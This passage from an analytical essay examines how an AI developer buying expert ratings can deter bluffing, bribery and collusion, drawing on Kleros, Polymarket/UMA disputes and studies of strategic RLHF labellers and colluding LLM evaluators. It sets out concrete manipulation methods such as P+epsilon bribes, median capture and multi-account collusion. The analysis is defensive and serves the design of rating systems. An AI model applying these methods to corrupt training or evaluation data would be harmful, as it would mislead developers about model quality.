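The buyer could raise the stake further, but at the original $10 fee and with a perfect check, the expert leaves by the time the bluffer is losing $11 a rating. So no stake that she would accept can deter a bluffer whose outside gain is above $11. To go higher, the buyer also has to raise the fee. Adding an outside gain to the earlier calculation gives

lowest fee = lowest workable fee without an outside gain + outside gain × expert's overturned share ÷ (expert's upheld share − bluffer's upheld share).

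With a perfect check, the fraction is 0.15 ÷ 0.30, so each extra dollar of outside gain adds 50 cents to the fee. With the check that is right 70% of the time, the fraction is 0.36 ÷ 0.12, so each extra dollar adds $3. The table shows the lowest fee that works and the stake that goes with it.

| Outside gain per rating | Fee and stake, perfect check | Fee and stake, 70% check |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9.50 and $34 | $42 and $66 |
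| $100 | $54.50 and $289 | $312 and $546 |
| $1,000 | $504.50 and $2,839 | $3,012 and $5,346 |

Few experts could post the larger stakes. The expert who needed a $5,600 deposit for $20 stakes would need about $795,000 for $2,839 stakes. A rich bluffer could deposit that much and get most of it back. Depositing $1 million for two weeks costs only about $1,900 in lost interest at 5% a year.

### Buying a record

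Random assignment makes it more expensive for a rater to reach the few items he cares about, because he has to work through many others first. If one item in 1,000 matters to him, bluffing through the rest costs about $3,500, but he can avoid most of that cost by doing them properly.

Suppose most items in the queue are easy, and a careful non-chemist gets those right 90% of the time. Out of 100 items, he rates 95 easy ones carefully and gives deliberately wrong answers on the five that matter to him. Even if every rating is checked perfectly, settlement upholds 85.5% of his ratings on average, slightly more than the expert's 85%. He earns $565, compared with her $550, before accounting for effort. If the buyer checks only a sample, most of the five wrong answers will go uncorrected.

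He could also pay a real chemist to use his account. By the 5% standard, a buyer needs 22 settled ratings to recognise an expert. At $20 per rating, he would pay the chemist $440, and her ratings would earn back an average of $121 after lost stakes. He would therefore spend about $320, on average, for an account that passes the test 19 times in 20.

A buyer can make this harder by keeping a separate record for the kind of item that matters most and hiding known-answer questions among those items. But someone paid by a developer to favour its model may recognise that model's writing style and so tell which items are real.

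### When money also buys votes

In Kleros, a larger stake improves the chance of getting a seat on the panel, but each seat carries one vote. Other systems count one vote per token. Their designers argue that people with more tokens have more to lose from a bad decision, so they will vote more carefully. *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (Tsoukalas and Falk, 2020) examined that argument with a mathematical model.

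In the model, a group of token holders estimates the quality of a product. Quality varies around a known average, with variance V. Each holder sees a signal, which is the true quality plus a random error with variance v, and votes by submitting a number. The platform averages the votes, weighted by each holder's share of the tokens, t. The more accurate the result, the more the tokens are worth, and each holder benefits in proportion to their share.

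An honest voter reports the best estimate she can make from her own signal. She starts at the average and moves towards the signal by V ÷ (V + v) of the distance. A strategic voter also considers how many tokens everyone holds and how good their information is, and moves by

(1 ÷ t) × (V ÷ v) ÷ (1 + the sum of V ÷ v over all voters).

Dividing by t cancels the weight the platform applies, so each person's information counts according to its quality. For example, suppose average quality is 50 and two people each see a signal of 60, with V equal to v. Honest voters would each report 55. A strategic voter with 20% of the tokens reports 66.7, and one with 80% reports 54.2. The weighted average is 56.7, which is the best estimate possible from the two signals.

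If everyone is strategic, the platform is as accurate as possible, but it would be just as accurate if every vote counted equally. A single honest voter makes the platform less accurate, and accuracy falls further as more people vote honestly. When everyone votes honestly and has equally good information, equal votes are always at least as accurate as token-weighted ones. For example, if ten raters score an answer and each is typically off by 10 points, their average with equal votes is typically off by 3.2 points. If one rater holds half the tokens and the other nine share the rest equally, the weighted average is typically off by 5.3 points.

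Weighting votes by tokens can help if the best-informed people also hold the most tokens, but not if their share is too large. In one example with two honest voters, token weighting did better than equal votes only when the better-informed voter held between half and about 90% of the tokens. Averaged over every possible split, equal votes came about a third closer to the ideal than token-weighted votes.

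Tsoukalas and Falk then let strategic voters work to improve their signals. People with more tokens worked harder, as the platforms' designers claim, but they did so because they owned more of the benefit. They would have worked just as hard if all votes had counted equally. The best distribution gives people tokens in proportion to the cube of their precision, which is the inverse of their error variance v, so a rater with half the error variance should hold eight times as many tokens. Trading might move holdings towards that distribution if the same people keep voting on similar topics, but the model doesn't include buying tokens.

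The model also assumes votes are numbers. A voter who can only answer yes or no can't exaggerate to make up for a small holding. The most important limit is that everyone in the model profits from accuracy and nobody has an outside gain. A participant who earned more from a wrong answer would use the same voting weight to push the result away from the truth. To shift the result by 10 points, someone with half the tokens has to move their vote by 20 points, while someone with 1% has to move theirs by 1,000.

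### How much influence one rater can have

The damage from one dishonest rater also depends on how the developer combines ratings during training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labellers who misreport their preferences to steer a model towards what they want. They proved that with existing training methods, a single such labeller can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare, the combined benefit to everyone involved.

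So no upper limit on the harm holds in every case. If a participant's outside gain grows with his influence, a buyer can't be sure in advance that any stake is large enough. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and doesn't show that an ordinary rater with a few hundred labels could do much harm.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can benefit by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any such method must do k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of labellers. Their median-based compromise is only approximately strategyproof, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and samples grow, provided the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

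A median limits how much one dishonest rater can change the result. If 99 people score something as 5 and one reports 10,000, the mean is about 105, but the median is still 5. This is also a drawback for a buyer of expertise, because a lone expert who is right when 99 others are wrong has as little influence as the dishonest rater.

### Who settles disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. A dispute starts a second round of proposals. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to a vote by holders of UMA, the token of a separate service that settles factual questions for blockchain programs. Each token counts as one vote, and voters on the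 losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

In March 2025, $7 million of bets depended on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States by the end of the month. Nobody had signed a deal, but the market resolved to yes after a large UMA holder voted that way. Schuh says this holder had about 25% of the voting power and changed the outcome. A news report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, traced about 1.3 million tokens to one account and said the episode didn't seem to have made much money for anyone involved, which leaves the motive unclear.

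UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too early but defended the voting process, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). It promised clearer rules. But it gave no refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

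Someone who holds a quarter of the votes needs more than a third of the remaining votes to decide a result, and how easily he gets them depends on the other voters' skill. Suppose 75 other people hold 1% each and vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If they are all bluffers who are right 55% of the time, the large holder can make a wrong answer win about 97% of the time, but if they are experts who are right 85% of the time, he almost never can. Among bluffers he would also have an excellent record, because his own votes help determine which answer counts as right.

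That makes a later Bloomberg analysis hard to interpret. It found that nine of the more than 6,400 wallets (blockchain accounts) that had voted over three years held about half the voting power. According to CryptoRank's report on the analysis, these nine were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they took part in. They may have won because they judged well, because they voted as they expected the majority to vote, or because their own votes made up the majority.

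Real voters don't act independently either. Several people told DL News that the penalties encourage token holders to vote as they expect others to. The outlet also saw a conversation in which one holder admitted voting against their own view of a market. In 26 of 30 disputes, at least 95% of the votes went to the winning answer, though easy questions would also produce majorities that large.

*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) gives a clearer example, a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. When a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for yes, the market-implied chance of yes rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that credible reporting didn't support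 yes. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to no.

### Voters with bets on the outcome

Devor also looked for outside gains in a random sample of 50 Polymarket disputes settled by UMA votes. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the result, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found a direct financial interest in only about one dispute in five. The gap between 72% and 20% is too big to be due to sampling luck, so the two investigations probably counted different things. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts.

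Votes that match bets don't prove that the bets influenced the votes. Someone who believes the answer is yes will bet on yes and vote for it. A better test would compare how people with and without bets voted on the same disputes. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the votes in question were too small to affect any outcome.

Polymarket replied that voters who choose the wrong answer lose part of their stake, and that this discourages them from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. The deterrent works only if the penalty is larger than the bet. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, 1.3 million UMA tokens were worth $663,000. If a losing vote cost 1% of that, the holder would lose $6,630 and could recover it with a modest bet. The penalty also applies only to the losing side of the vote, so a holder who forces through a wrong answer pays nothing.

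The token's price also affects how much it costs to influence disputes. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, so a quarter of them would cost $11.5 million at that price, and fewer would be enough because not everyone votes. Buying that many would push up the price, but the buyer could sell them later. If the tokens had lost a fifth of their value by then, the buyer would have lost $2.3 million in exchange for influence over many disputes.

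In August 2025, UMA limited who could propose results but did not change how voting worked. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports an initial list of 37 approved addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users with more than 20 proposals and over 95% accuracy. Critics called the change a step towards centralisation and said that clearer market rules would help more.

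The accuracy requirement is open to the same objection as the bluffer's purchased record. According to Polymarket, only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote over 12 months, so someone could easily qualify by proposing the results of 21 obvious markets, without showing any skill on disputed ones.

By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 disputed markets had gone to arbitration that year, already more than in all of 2025. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. Polymarket plans its own token, which could replace UMA in disputes, but The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* gives no launch date. A new token wouldn't solve the problem if large holders could still outvote everyone else.

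Chepkova suggests that Polymarket had a legal reason to leave decisions to outsiders, since doing so supported its claim to operate outside the US commodities regulator's jurisdiction. Kalshi, a regulated competitor, makes the final decision on its own markets. A company that buys AI ratings usually has no comparable reason to hand the decision to anonymous token holders.

### A contested case at Kleros

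A 2022 insurance dispute, Kleros case 1170, raised similar questions about a court with randomly drawn jurors. The claimant alleged that linked accounts had held more than half the votes in several rounds. The reply was that staking had risen to protect the court from an attacker. Both explanations come from interested parties, and the voting pattern alone can't show which is right.

To an outsider, defending a court can look the same as capturing it. Suppose an attacker holds $40,000 of the $100,000 staked in a court. To reduce the attacker's share to 20%, a defender has to add $100,000, which gives the defender half the draw weight. The outsider would see only that one participant arrived during a dispute and took half the seats on average.

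Better evidence would include when the accounts staked, who funded them, and whether their owners stood to gain from the ruling. It would also help if someone with the right expertise and no interest in the result read the insurance policy and decided whether it covered the claim. Even if the defender was sincere, a court that depends on such rescues needs honest participants as rich as its attackers.

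### What the remedies cost honest raters

A cap on each person's share of the work limits how much influence money can buy. In the comparison of two models, a cap of 1% would reduce the biased rater's effect from 4 percentage points to 0.4. The cap also takes work away from good raters. If the buyer has only 30 qualified chemists, a 1% cap leaves 70% of the items unrated.

Giving each person one vote would have left the large UMA holder with no more say than anyone else. Honest raters would have to prove their identity, and better-informed raters could no longer gain influence by staking more. Tsoukalas and Falk's results suggest that losing this influence usually does little harm. But a pool full of bluffers will still outvote an expert.

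Excluding people with poor records works no matter how rich they are. If a perfect check exposes a bluffer after 22 ratings, he has lost about $77 and left the buyer with ten wrong ratings. But each such test also excludes about 5% of experts through bad luck. If the buyer repeated it every 22 ratings, half the experts who do 20 ratings a day would be excluded after about three working weeks. Judging people on 100 ratings, and excluding anyone with fewer than 70 upheld, would remove fewer than one expert in a thousand, but each bluffer would supply about 45 wrong ratings before leaving. The buyer also has to stop excluded bluffers from coming back under other names, and a careful record-builder would pass both tests.

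Conflict-of-interest rules can remove the people who know most. A UMA community group expelled a prominent member over allegations of market manipulation. The member admitted voting on markets while holding positions in them, but told the Wall Street Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest." The objection has some merit. Suppose a chemist has a conflict on one item in ten, where she always votes for her own interest and is right half the time. If she is right 85% of the time on the other items, she is right 81.5% of the time overall, far more often than a bluffer with no conflict. Removing her only from the items where she has a conflict would be better, and she would lose a tenth of her work. That rule is hard to enforce among anonymous voters, because the buyer has to know who she is and what she stands to gain.

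Scaling stakes to wealth would make a loss matter more equally to everyone. If someone with $20,000 stakes $20, someone with $10 million would stake $10,000. But a rich expert earning the usual $10 fee would lose about $1,500 a rating on average. To keep the same break-even accuracy, the buyer would have to pay her $5,000 a rating. Raters would also have to disclose their finances, and a rich bluffer could hide his wealth or work through someone poorer.

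The buyer can also reduce the outside gain. Schuh advises using a court only for disputes worth less than the cheapest way to capture it, by buying stake or bribing jurors. A laboratory seldom knows what a rating is worth to an outsider, but it can avoid letting a few ratings decide a release or a contract. It can also hide which developer's model wrote each answer, and remove obvious stylistic clues where that doesn't affect the judgement. Hiding the developer's name doesn't hinder an honest rater, and makes it harder for a biased one to know which answer to favour.

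## Testing the design against raters who coordinate

A rich bluffer can keep paying for his wrong ratings, but bluffers who coordinate may not have to pay at all. Suppose the software draws two bluffers and one expert for a panel that settles ratings by majority, and the majority divides the fees and any lost stakes, as in Kleros. The table assumes the usual $10 fee and $20 stake, and compares bluffers who guess separately with bluffers who agree to make the same guess. The shared guess is still right only 55% of the time.

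| | Bluffers guess separately | Bluffers make the same guess |
|---|---|---|
| Each bluffer | earns $9.55 | earns $16.98 |
| Expert, after effort | earns $7.90 | loses $6.95 |
| Panel is right | 72% | 55% |

Because the bluffers agree with each other, they always form the majority. They never lose a stake, and they collect the expert's stake on the 46.5% of items where she disagrees with them. Anyone who judges raters by how often they match the ruling will think the bluffers are the best on the panel, even though they know no more chemistry than before.

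Raters can end up voting together in several ways, which defeat different parts of the scheme.

| Form of coordination | What it defeats | Why a bluffer's votes become coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on an answer | Settlement by comparing raters | He knows how the others will vote |
| One person runs several accounts | The random draw, and limits on each account | His other accounts vote with him |
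| An outsider offers a bribe | The stake, because the bribe covers the loss | The offer tells everyone which answer to expect |
| Raters consult the same AI model | The panel, because its votes are no longer independent | The model gives them all the same answer |

### Agreement without a meeting

Raters can settle on an answer without discussing it. In an early Kleros pilot called Doges on Trial, jurors decided whether images showed a Doge, the Shiba Inu from a popular internet joke. The court's policy required only that a Doge be present. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports that 11 disputed images contained both a Shiba Inu and a cat. Jurors accepted two early on and rejected the other nine, becoming less willing to vote "Doge" over time. They had apparently learned how other jurors would vote, even though the written policy supported accepting the images.

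The same pilot shows how an expert can lose to this kind of agreement. "Doge" was also the title of the rulers of Venice, so a portrait of a doge arguably qualified. Kleros points out that a juror who knew this might still vote no because she wouldn't expect the others to know it. One such portrait lost 3–0. Another with explanatory text won 3–0, then 7–0 on appeal. A caption was enough to tell the other jurors what the expert knew, but an expert chemist would usually have much more to explain.

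A coordinated group may not need a majority to decide the result. Kleros warns that when a question has several similar honest answers, honest jurors divide their votes among them. Suppose ten raters score an answer from 1 to 5. Three give it a 3, three give it a 4, and four colluders give it a 1. If the most common score wins, the answer gets a 1. The median is 3, so a buyer of numerical ratings might prefer to use the median.

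### When colluders move the median

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested a scheme of this kind. In their system, CoEvalChain, people or organisations run a standard test on an AI model and report its score. They stake tokens, submit a hash of the score and reveal it later. The system divides 100 tokens among them according to how close each score is to the median of the batch:

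weight = exp(−(score − median)² ÷ 2σ²).

Each evaluator's share of the tokens is proportional to this weight. To set σ, the system takes every score's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances, and multiplies it by a number between 1 and 1.5. Suppose five evaluators report 70, 71, 72, 73 and 80, and σ is 1. The one who reported 72 gets about 43 tokens, those who reported 71 and 73 get 26 each, and the one who reported 70 gets 6. The evaluator who reported 80 gets almost nothing, even if the other four made the same mistake.

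If three of the five agree to report 80, the median becomes 80. The median distance is then zero, so the formula as written divides by zero. If the designers fixed this by giving σ a small minimum value, the three colluders would share all 100 tokens.

To simulate collusion, Yang and colleagues took 100 real scores for the model InternLM-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the scores with the same inflated figure, filtered out scores far from the median, and combined the rest. Without false scores, the model's combined score was 71.90, below the 72.46 of another model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 10% false scores, it rose to 72.70, which reversed the ranking. As the false share grew, the combined score moved further from the original and its margin of error shrank, making the result look more precise.

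When half the reports were false, the filter kept all 50 of them and only ten honest ones, so 83% of the remaining reports were false. If the inflated false score is above every honest score, the median falls between the two groups, and the filter treats most honest reports as outliers.

The two models started only 0.56 points apart, and colluders would need more reports to overturn a wider lead. But people judging difficult answers usually disagree more than evaluators running the same test, and a filter that tolerates this disagreement also lets colluders distort their reports further without being filtered out.

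The colluders in this simulation could all be one person. If 90 honest evaluators have one account each, someone who opens ten more controls 10% of the reports. At $20 per account, he stakes $200, which he gets back if the system accepts his reports. He can do the work once, or not at all, and collect ten rewards. A stake-weighted draw doesn't prevent this when every account submits a report and all reports count equally.

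### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, credited to Andrew Miller, that can take over a majority vote for free. Suppose voters earn P for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises a little more than P, written P + ε, to anyone who votes for the wrong answer, but pays only if that answer loses.

| | Vote for the right answer | Vote for the wrong answer, no bribe | Vote for the wrong answer, with the bribe |
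|---|---|---|---|
| Most others choose the right answer | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Most others choose the wrong answer | 0 | P | P |

With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by choosing the wrong answer, whatever the others do. If the voters care only about money, they all choose it, so the wrong answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The buyer then pays the voters their normal rewards for the wrong answer.

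On the chemistry terms, a juror gains $10 for matching the majority and loses $20 otherwise, so the briber has to promise more than $30. With an offer of $31, a juror who takes the bribe gains $11 if the wrong answer loses and $10 if it wins. On a panel of 31, the briber would pay at most $465, if 15 jurors take the bribe and the other 16 outvote them. The offer is especially attractive to bluffers because it guarantees them at least $10 even if they don't understand the question.

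A bigger stake forces the briber to promise more but doesn't raise the cost of a successful attack. Buterin discusses a proposal by Paul Sztorc to take more of the losing side's deposits when the vote is closer. The briber would then have to show that he could pay a much larger sum, but he still wouldn't have to spend it if the attack succeeded.

The briber's promise to pay has to be credible, and a smart contract can make it credible by holding the money. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) released working bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators. One creates a market for biasing the random numbers that Ethereum generates. If a court used those numbers to draw its jurors, a briber could try to influence the draw as well as the votes.

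### Appeals and counter-bribes

Appeals make the bribe harder to finance. To outbid the "lone voice of reason" reward on a panel of M jurors, the briber has to promise each juror more than $30 × M, and have $30 × M² available in case they all accept and then lose on appeal. The total is $270 for a panel of three and $28,830 for a panel of 31. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* quotes Kleros as claiming another advantage, that jurors have a reason to agree with people they can't communicate with because the software may not have drawn them yet.

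But a briber can avoid most of this expense by paying only the jurors in the final round, whose decision no later round can reverse. Buterin also worried that if voters expect a briber to control a distant later round, they have a reason to cooperate with him in every round before it.

Someone tried the final-round bribe in the Doges pilot, with payment guaranteed by a smart contract. The Kleros book that includes Lesaege and George's *Kleros and Augur* reports that the case went through five appeals. That was the maximum, so the last jurors knew that no appeal could follow. Only 24 of their 122 votes went to the side that paid the bribe. Across all rounds in which jurors couldn't lose by taking a guaranteed bribe, 33 of 163 votes went to the side that paid. One attack won two rounds before a community member appealed and a panel that was offered no bribe rejected it 14–0.

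These results are encouraging about jurors' honesty, but they come from few people. Only 49 accounts had staked in the pilot, and most jurors who faced several bribes either always accepted or always refused. Some said the bribes were too small. Others may have wanted the project to succeed, found the offer hard to understand or distrusted the attacker's software. Jurors also needed no special skill to recognise a dog, whereas a bluffer on a chemistry panel has no answer of his own that he's confident enough to defend.

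A party that would lose from a corrupt ruling can also offer a counter-bribe. The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that in such a contest the winner pays nothing, while the loser may have to pay almost half the voters. This favours whoever can lock up more money. The result may also become unpredictable, because voters earn most by choosing the side that loses. A reply to the post mentions a takeover battle, Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum, in which both sides apparently made offers of this kind to shareholders.

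The same reply describes a defence that doesn't need a rich opponent. If there are appeals and the winning voters split a fixed sum, some voters may gain by forcing further rounds until the briber can no longer cover his promises. Buterin explains that a plan to divide almost evenly, with just enough voters choosing the right answer to make the briber pay the rest, would fail because each voter would still earn more by always voting for the bribed answer.

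A laboratory that wants to fund a counter-bribe has a more basic problem. It doesn't know which answer is right.

### What hidden votes can prevent

Hiding votes until the voting closes doesn't stop the P + epsilon bribe, because the briber can check the votes once jurors reveal them. Keeping votes secret permanently would help, since the briber wouldn't know whom to pay.

Jurors may find other ways to prove how they voted. In the forum discussion that Jon opened, Kleros replies that a juror could set up a contract that destroys a deposit unless she votes as promised. Others mention cryptographic proofs that reveal a vote without revealing the secret number behind it. One participant answers that some voting systems make such proofs impossible but depend on a group of partly trusted servers. An AI company that collects ratings privately can take the place of those servers.

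Published totals can also reveal how individuals voted. In *B-Privacy*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues describe a voter with 1.2 votes when everyone else has exactly one. If the total for "no" ends in .2, she voted no. They tested attacks based on this idea on 3,844 past votes in 31 organisations governed by token holders, and recovered a significant share of individual choices from the totals alone. Adding random noise to the totals, while still announcing the correct winner, made bribery about 3.5 times as expensive on average.

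Even when all votes count equally, a 3–0 result reveals how everyone on a small panel voted. A payment statement that lists each stake a rater got back or lost shows how that rater voted. A buyer who wants to keep votes secret should avoid publishing the margin on small panels and should combine many ratings into each payment.

### Sharing one analysis

Jurors can also coordinate to save work. In vote pooling, one juror analyses the evidence and the others copy the verdict. These jurors may all be honest and skilled, but their votes reflect only one independent opinion.

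Suppose two of three equally skilled experts on a panel pool their votes and split the $3 cost of effort. Each of the two makes $12.33 per item, while the third loses 65 cents because the pair outvotes her whenever she disagrees. Pooling can thus drive out experts who work alone. If all three pool, each makes $9 instead of the average of $7 they would make working independently, but the buyer pays three people for one opinion, and the panel is right 85% of the time instead of 94%.

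Lesaege and George expect this to matter mainly in small courts or with very large pools, because members of a pool seldom land on the same panel in a large court. Specialist panels are drawn from small groups of raters, so it matters for them.

Pooling is hard to detect because good raters often agree anyway. Two experts working separately give the same verdict on about 75% of items, and the chance that they agree 11 times in a row is just under 4%. In a pool of 30, a given pair sits on the same three-person panel about once in 145 items, so it takes around 1,600 items for them to share 11. The pool also contains 435 pairs, and about 17 of them would agree on all 11 shared items by chance. Poolers who know about the test can occasionally disagree on purpose to avoid detection.

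### When raters copy the same AI model

Raters who consult the same AI model share an analysis even if they have never met. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this in multiple-choice ratings, which include no written text to examine. They cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI to cheat on a summarising task.

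Their method changes one step of correlated agreement, the rule that subtracts the matches two raters would get by chance. The buyer asks an AI model the raters' questions. The buyer then estimates the chance matches by pairing only items on which the model gave the same answer, so agreement that comes entirely from the model cancels out.

The next table applies this to the chemistry example. The AI model picks the better answer 80% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to the raters', and copiers get exactly the answers the buyer got. Scores are in points per 100.

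| Pair of raters | Ordinary correlated agreement | After allowing for the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 24.5 | 15.7 |
| An expert and a bluffer who guesses alone | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| An expert and a copier | 21 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 50 | 0 |

The ordinary rule gives two copiers twice the score of two experts. The new rule gives them nothing, but it also leaves less of the experts' score. If the model is right with probability c, the share that remains is

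4c(1 − c).

If a model is right 95% of the time, two experts would score only 4.7 points, and if it is right 99% of the time, they would score less than one point. The buyer would then need far more ratings to tell experts from copiers.

Real copiers may use a different model from the buyer's, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang and colleagues proved that their score works against any form of cheating if the buyer's AI answers account for nearly all the agreement that copying creates. The answers didn't account for that much in tests with five models, including GPT-4. The researchers also proved a weaker result for raters who do some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. This result requires people to agree with each other more than the AI agrees with people or with itself, after allowing for the buyer's AI answers. That condition generally held when the buyer used the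 same model as the copiers.

The researchers tested the detection of cheaters on two datasets. In one, workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, ordinary raters and experts had compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often each method scored an honest rater above a cheater. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

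| Ratings | Plain agreement | Ordinary correlated agreement | After allowing for the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The improvement was large only for comparisons of AI answers, the task closest to the one considered here. The new rule was also more dependable on that task. In the worst tenth of trials, the ordinary rule scored 0.43 or below, which is worse than guessing, while the new rule scored 0.77 or below. In most cases, the buyer could beat the ordinary rule with AI answers to only half the questions.

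A score of 0.85 means the cheater ranks higher than an honest rater in about 15% of comparisons, so it is better for deciding whom to investigate than for justifying slashing. The study treated all the original raters as honest, although some may have been cheating already. It also could not reward skill, because it counted careless or mistaken raters as honest too.

### When the model is better than the rater

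In the example, a bluffer who is right 55% of the time can raise his accuracy to 80% by copying the model. This gives the buyer better labels, but the buyer could have asked the model directly and saved the fee.

Suppose the model improves until it is right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the expert. The majority vote of three people who copy the model is then right slightly more often than that of three independent experts. But the copiers agree on every item, including the 5% the model gets wrong, so the buyer can't tell from their votes which items to check for mistakes.

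An expert who works independently, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, disagrees with it on 18.5 of every 100 items. The model is right in most of those disagreements, but they include 4.25 of its five errors. If a perfect audit costs $60 an item, auditing only the disagreements costs $1,110 plus the expert's pay, compared with $6,000 for auditing all 100 items. The expert is therefore useful for oversight even though her own ratings are less accurate than the model's. She would be less useful if she tended to be wrong on the same items as the model.

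Majority settlement discourages this work. On a panel with two raters who copy the model, the expert earns an average of $1.45 per item after subtracting the cost of her effort, while copying the model would earn her $10. The buyer could ask her to submit her own verdict before seeing the model's. The buyer could then send disagreements to an audit and settle her stake on the audit's result. She could still consult the model secretly, so the buyer would also need to test for copying.

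Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that human judgement is the standard. That makes sense when a developer wants to know what people prefer or find offensive. But for a chemistry question with a correct answer, the score would rank a rater who bluffs independently above one who copies the model and is right 95% of the time. The score measures whether a rater adds information that the model lacks, so the buyer has to decide whether that is what they are paying for.

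### Tests to run before launch

A buyer can plant colluders in a pilot whose ratings nobody will use. Some raters would secretly agree on answers while others worked normally, and the buyer would add colluders until the ruling changed or the experts began to lose money. The pilot should include both known experts and known bluffers, because colluders who fail against honest experts may succeed easily when most of the honest votes are guesses. The buyer could also offer some raters a guaranteed P + epsilon bribe, after telling everyone that the pilot may include staged attacks.

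Known-answer questions can reveal shared mistakes. If two raters are each right 85% of the time and err independently, they should both be wrong on an average of 4.5 out of 200 questions. If they copy the same source, which is also right 85% of the time, that average rises to 30. Some questions mislead everyone, so the buyer should compare each pair with other pairs on the same questions. Questions with several wrong options work better, because independent raters are less likely to choose the same wrong answer.

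The buyer should include questions that popular AI models get wrong. On ten such questions, someone who copies a model's answers would get all ten wrong, while an expert who is still right 85% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of getting five or fewer right. These questions may be harder for experts too, so the buyer should try them on known experts first. The buyer also has to replace them as the models improve.

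The order of votes can reveal copying when earlier votes are visible. In the Doges pilot, Kleros counted the losing votes that jurors cast after the outcome was clear. Copying by late voters would have made such votes very rare. Kleros found 11, compared with about 13 expected from a random order, so the test gave no convincing evidence of copying.

Identity checks can stop one person from running several accounts, but they can't stop raters from coordinating their answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about groups of robots and other AI agents in *Breaking the Secret*. They propose rewarding members who report collusion, with a deposit to discourage false accusations. Colluders might respond by making each member put up money that is lost if that member informs, so a buyer who adopts the idea should test that response in the pilot.

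A buyer might also try to prevent shared mistakes by choosing raters with different backgrounds. CoEvalChain's selection rule weighs a candidate's quality against their similarity to people already chosen, measured by skills, employer, job and education. In a specialist field, this can favor less expert candidates. Suppose the rule gives quality and similarity a weight of one half each, and one chemist is already on the panel. A second chemist with a quality score of 0.9 and a similarity score of 0.9 gets a total of zero, while a historian with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.2 and is chosen. The buyer should first require everyone to pass a chemistry test, then look for variety among those who pass.

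## Judging whether a running system selects experts

In a pilot, the buyer knows which raters are bluffers because the buyer put them there, but once the system is running, the buyer has to infer this from the figures it produces. The easiest figures to collect are the share of votes that match the ruling, the total amount staked and the number of cases closed, but all of these can look good even when the raters are guessing.

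### What a high coherence rate can hide

When three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, so the coherence rate can't fall below 67%. Three coin tossers average 75%. The table compares four panels of three in the chemistry example, where the longer answer is better 70% of the time.

| Panel | Coherent votes | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tossers | 75% | 50% |
| Bluffers | 75% | 57% |
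| Experts | 87% | 94% |
| Raters who always pick the longer answer | 100% | 70% |

An operator who judged panels by coherence alone would choose the last panel. A preview of the Kleros interface, *Court Overview*, ranks "Top Jurors" by a score from 0 to 100 that reflects coherent voting. An adjustment keeps jurors with few votes from ranking too high by luck, but a juror who always follows the crowd will still score well.

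Kleros has seen jurors do this. Its busiest court in 2025, the xDai Curation Court, hears disputes over entries in public lists, and votes there are visible as jurors cast them. Kleros' *KIP-87* (2026), a proposal to its token holders, reports several cases in which jurors reacted to earlier votes instead of judging independently. First-round votes tended towards unanimity, and jurors on appeal tended to follow the earlier ruling. The proposal includes no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. But such copying raises coherence while lowering accuracy, as it did among the experts who pooled their votes.

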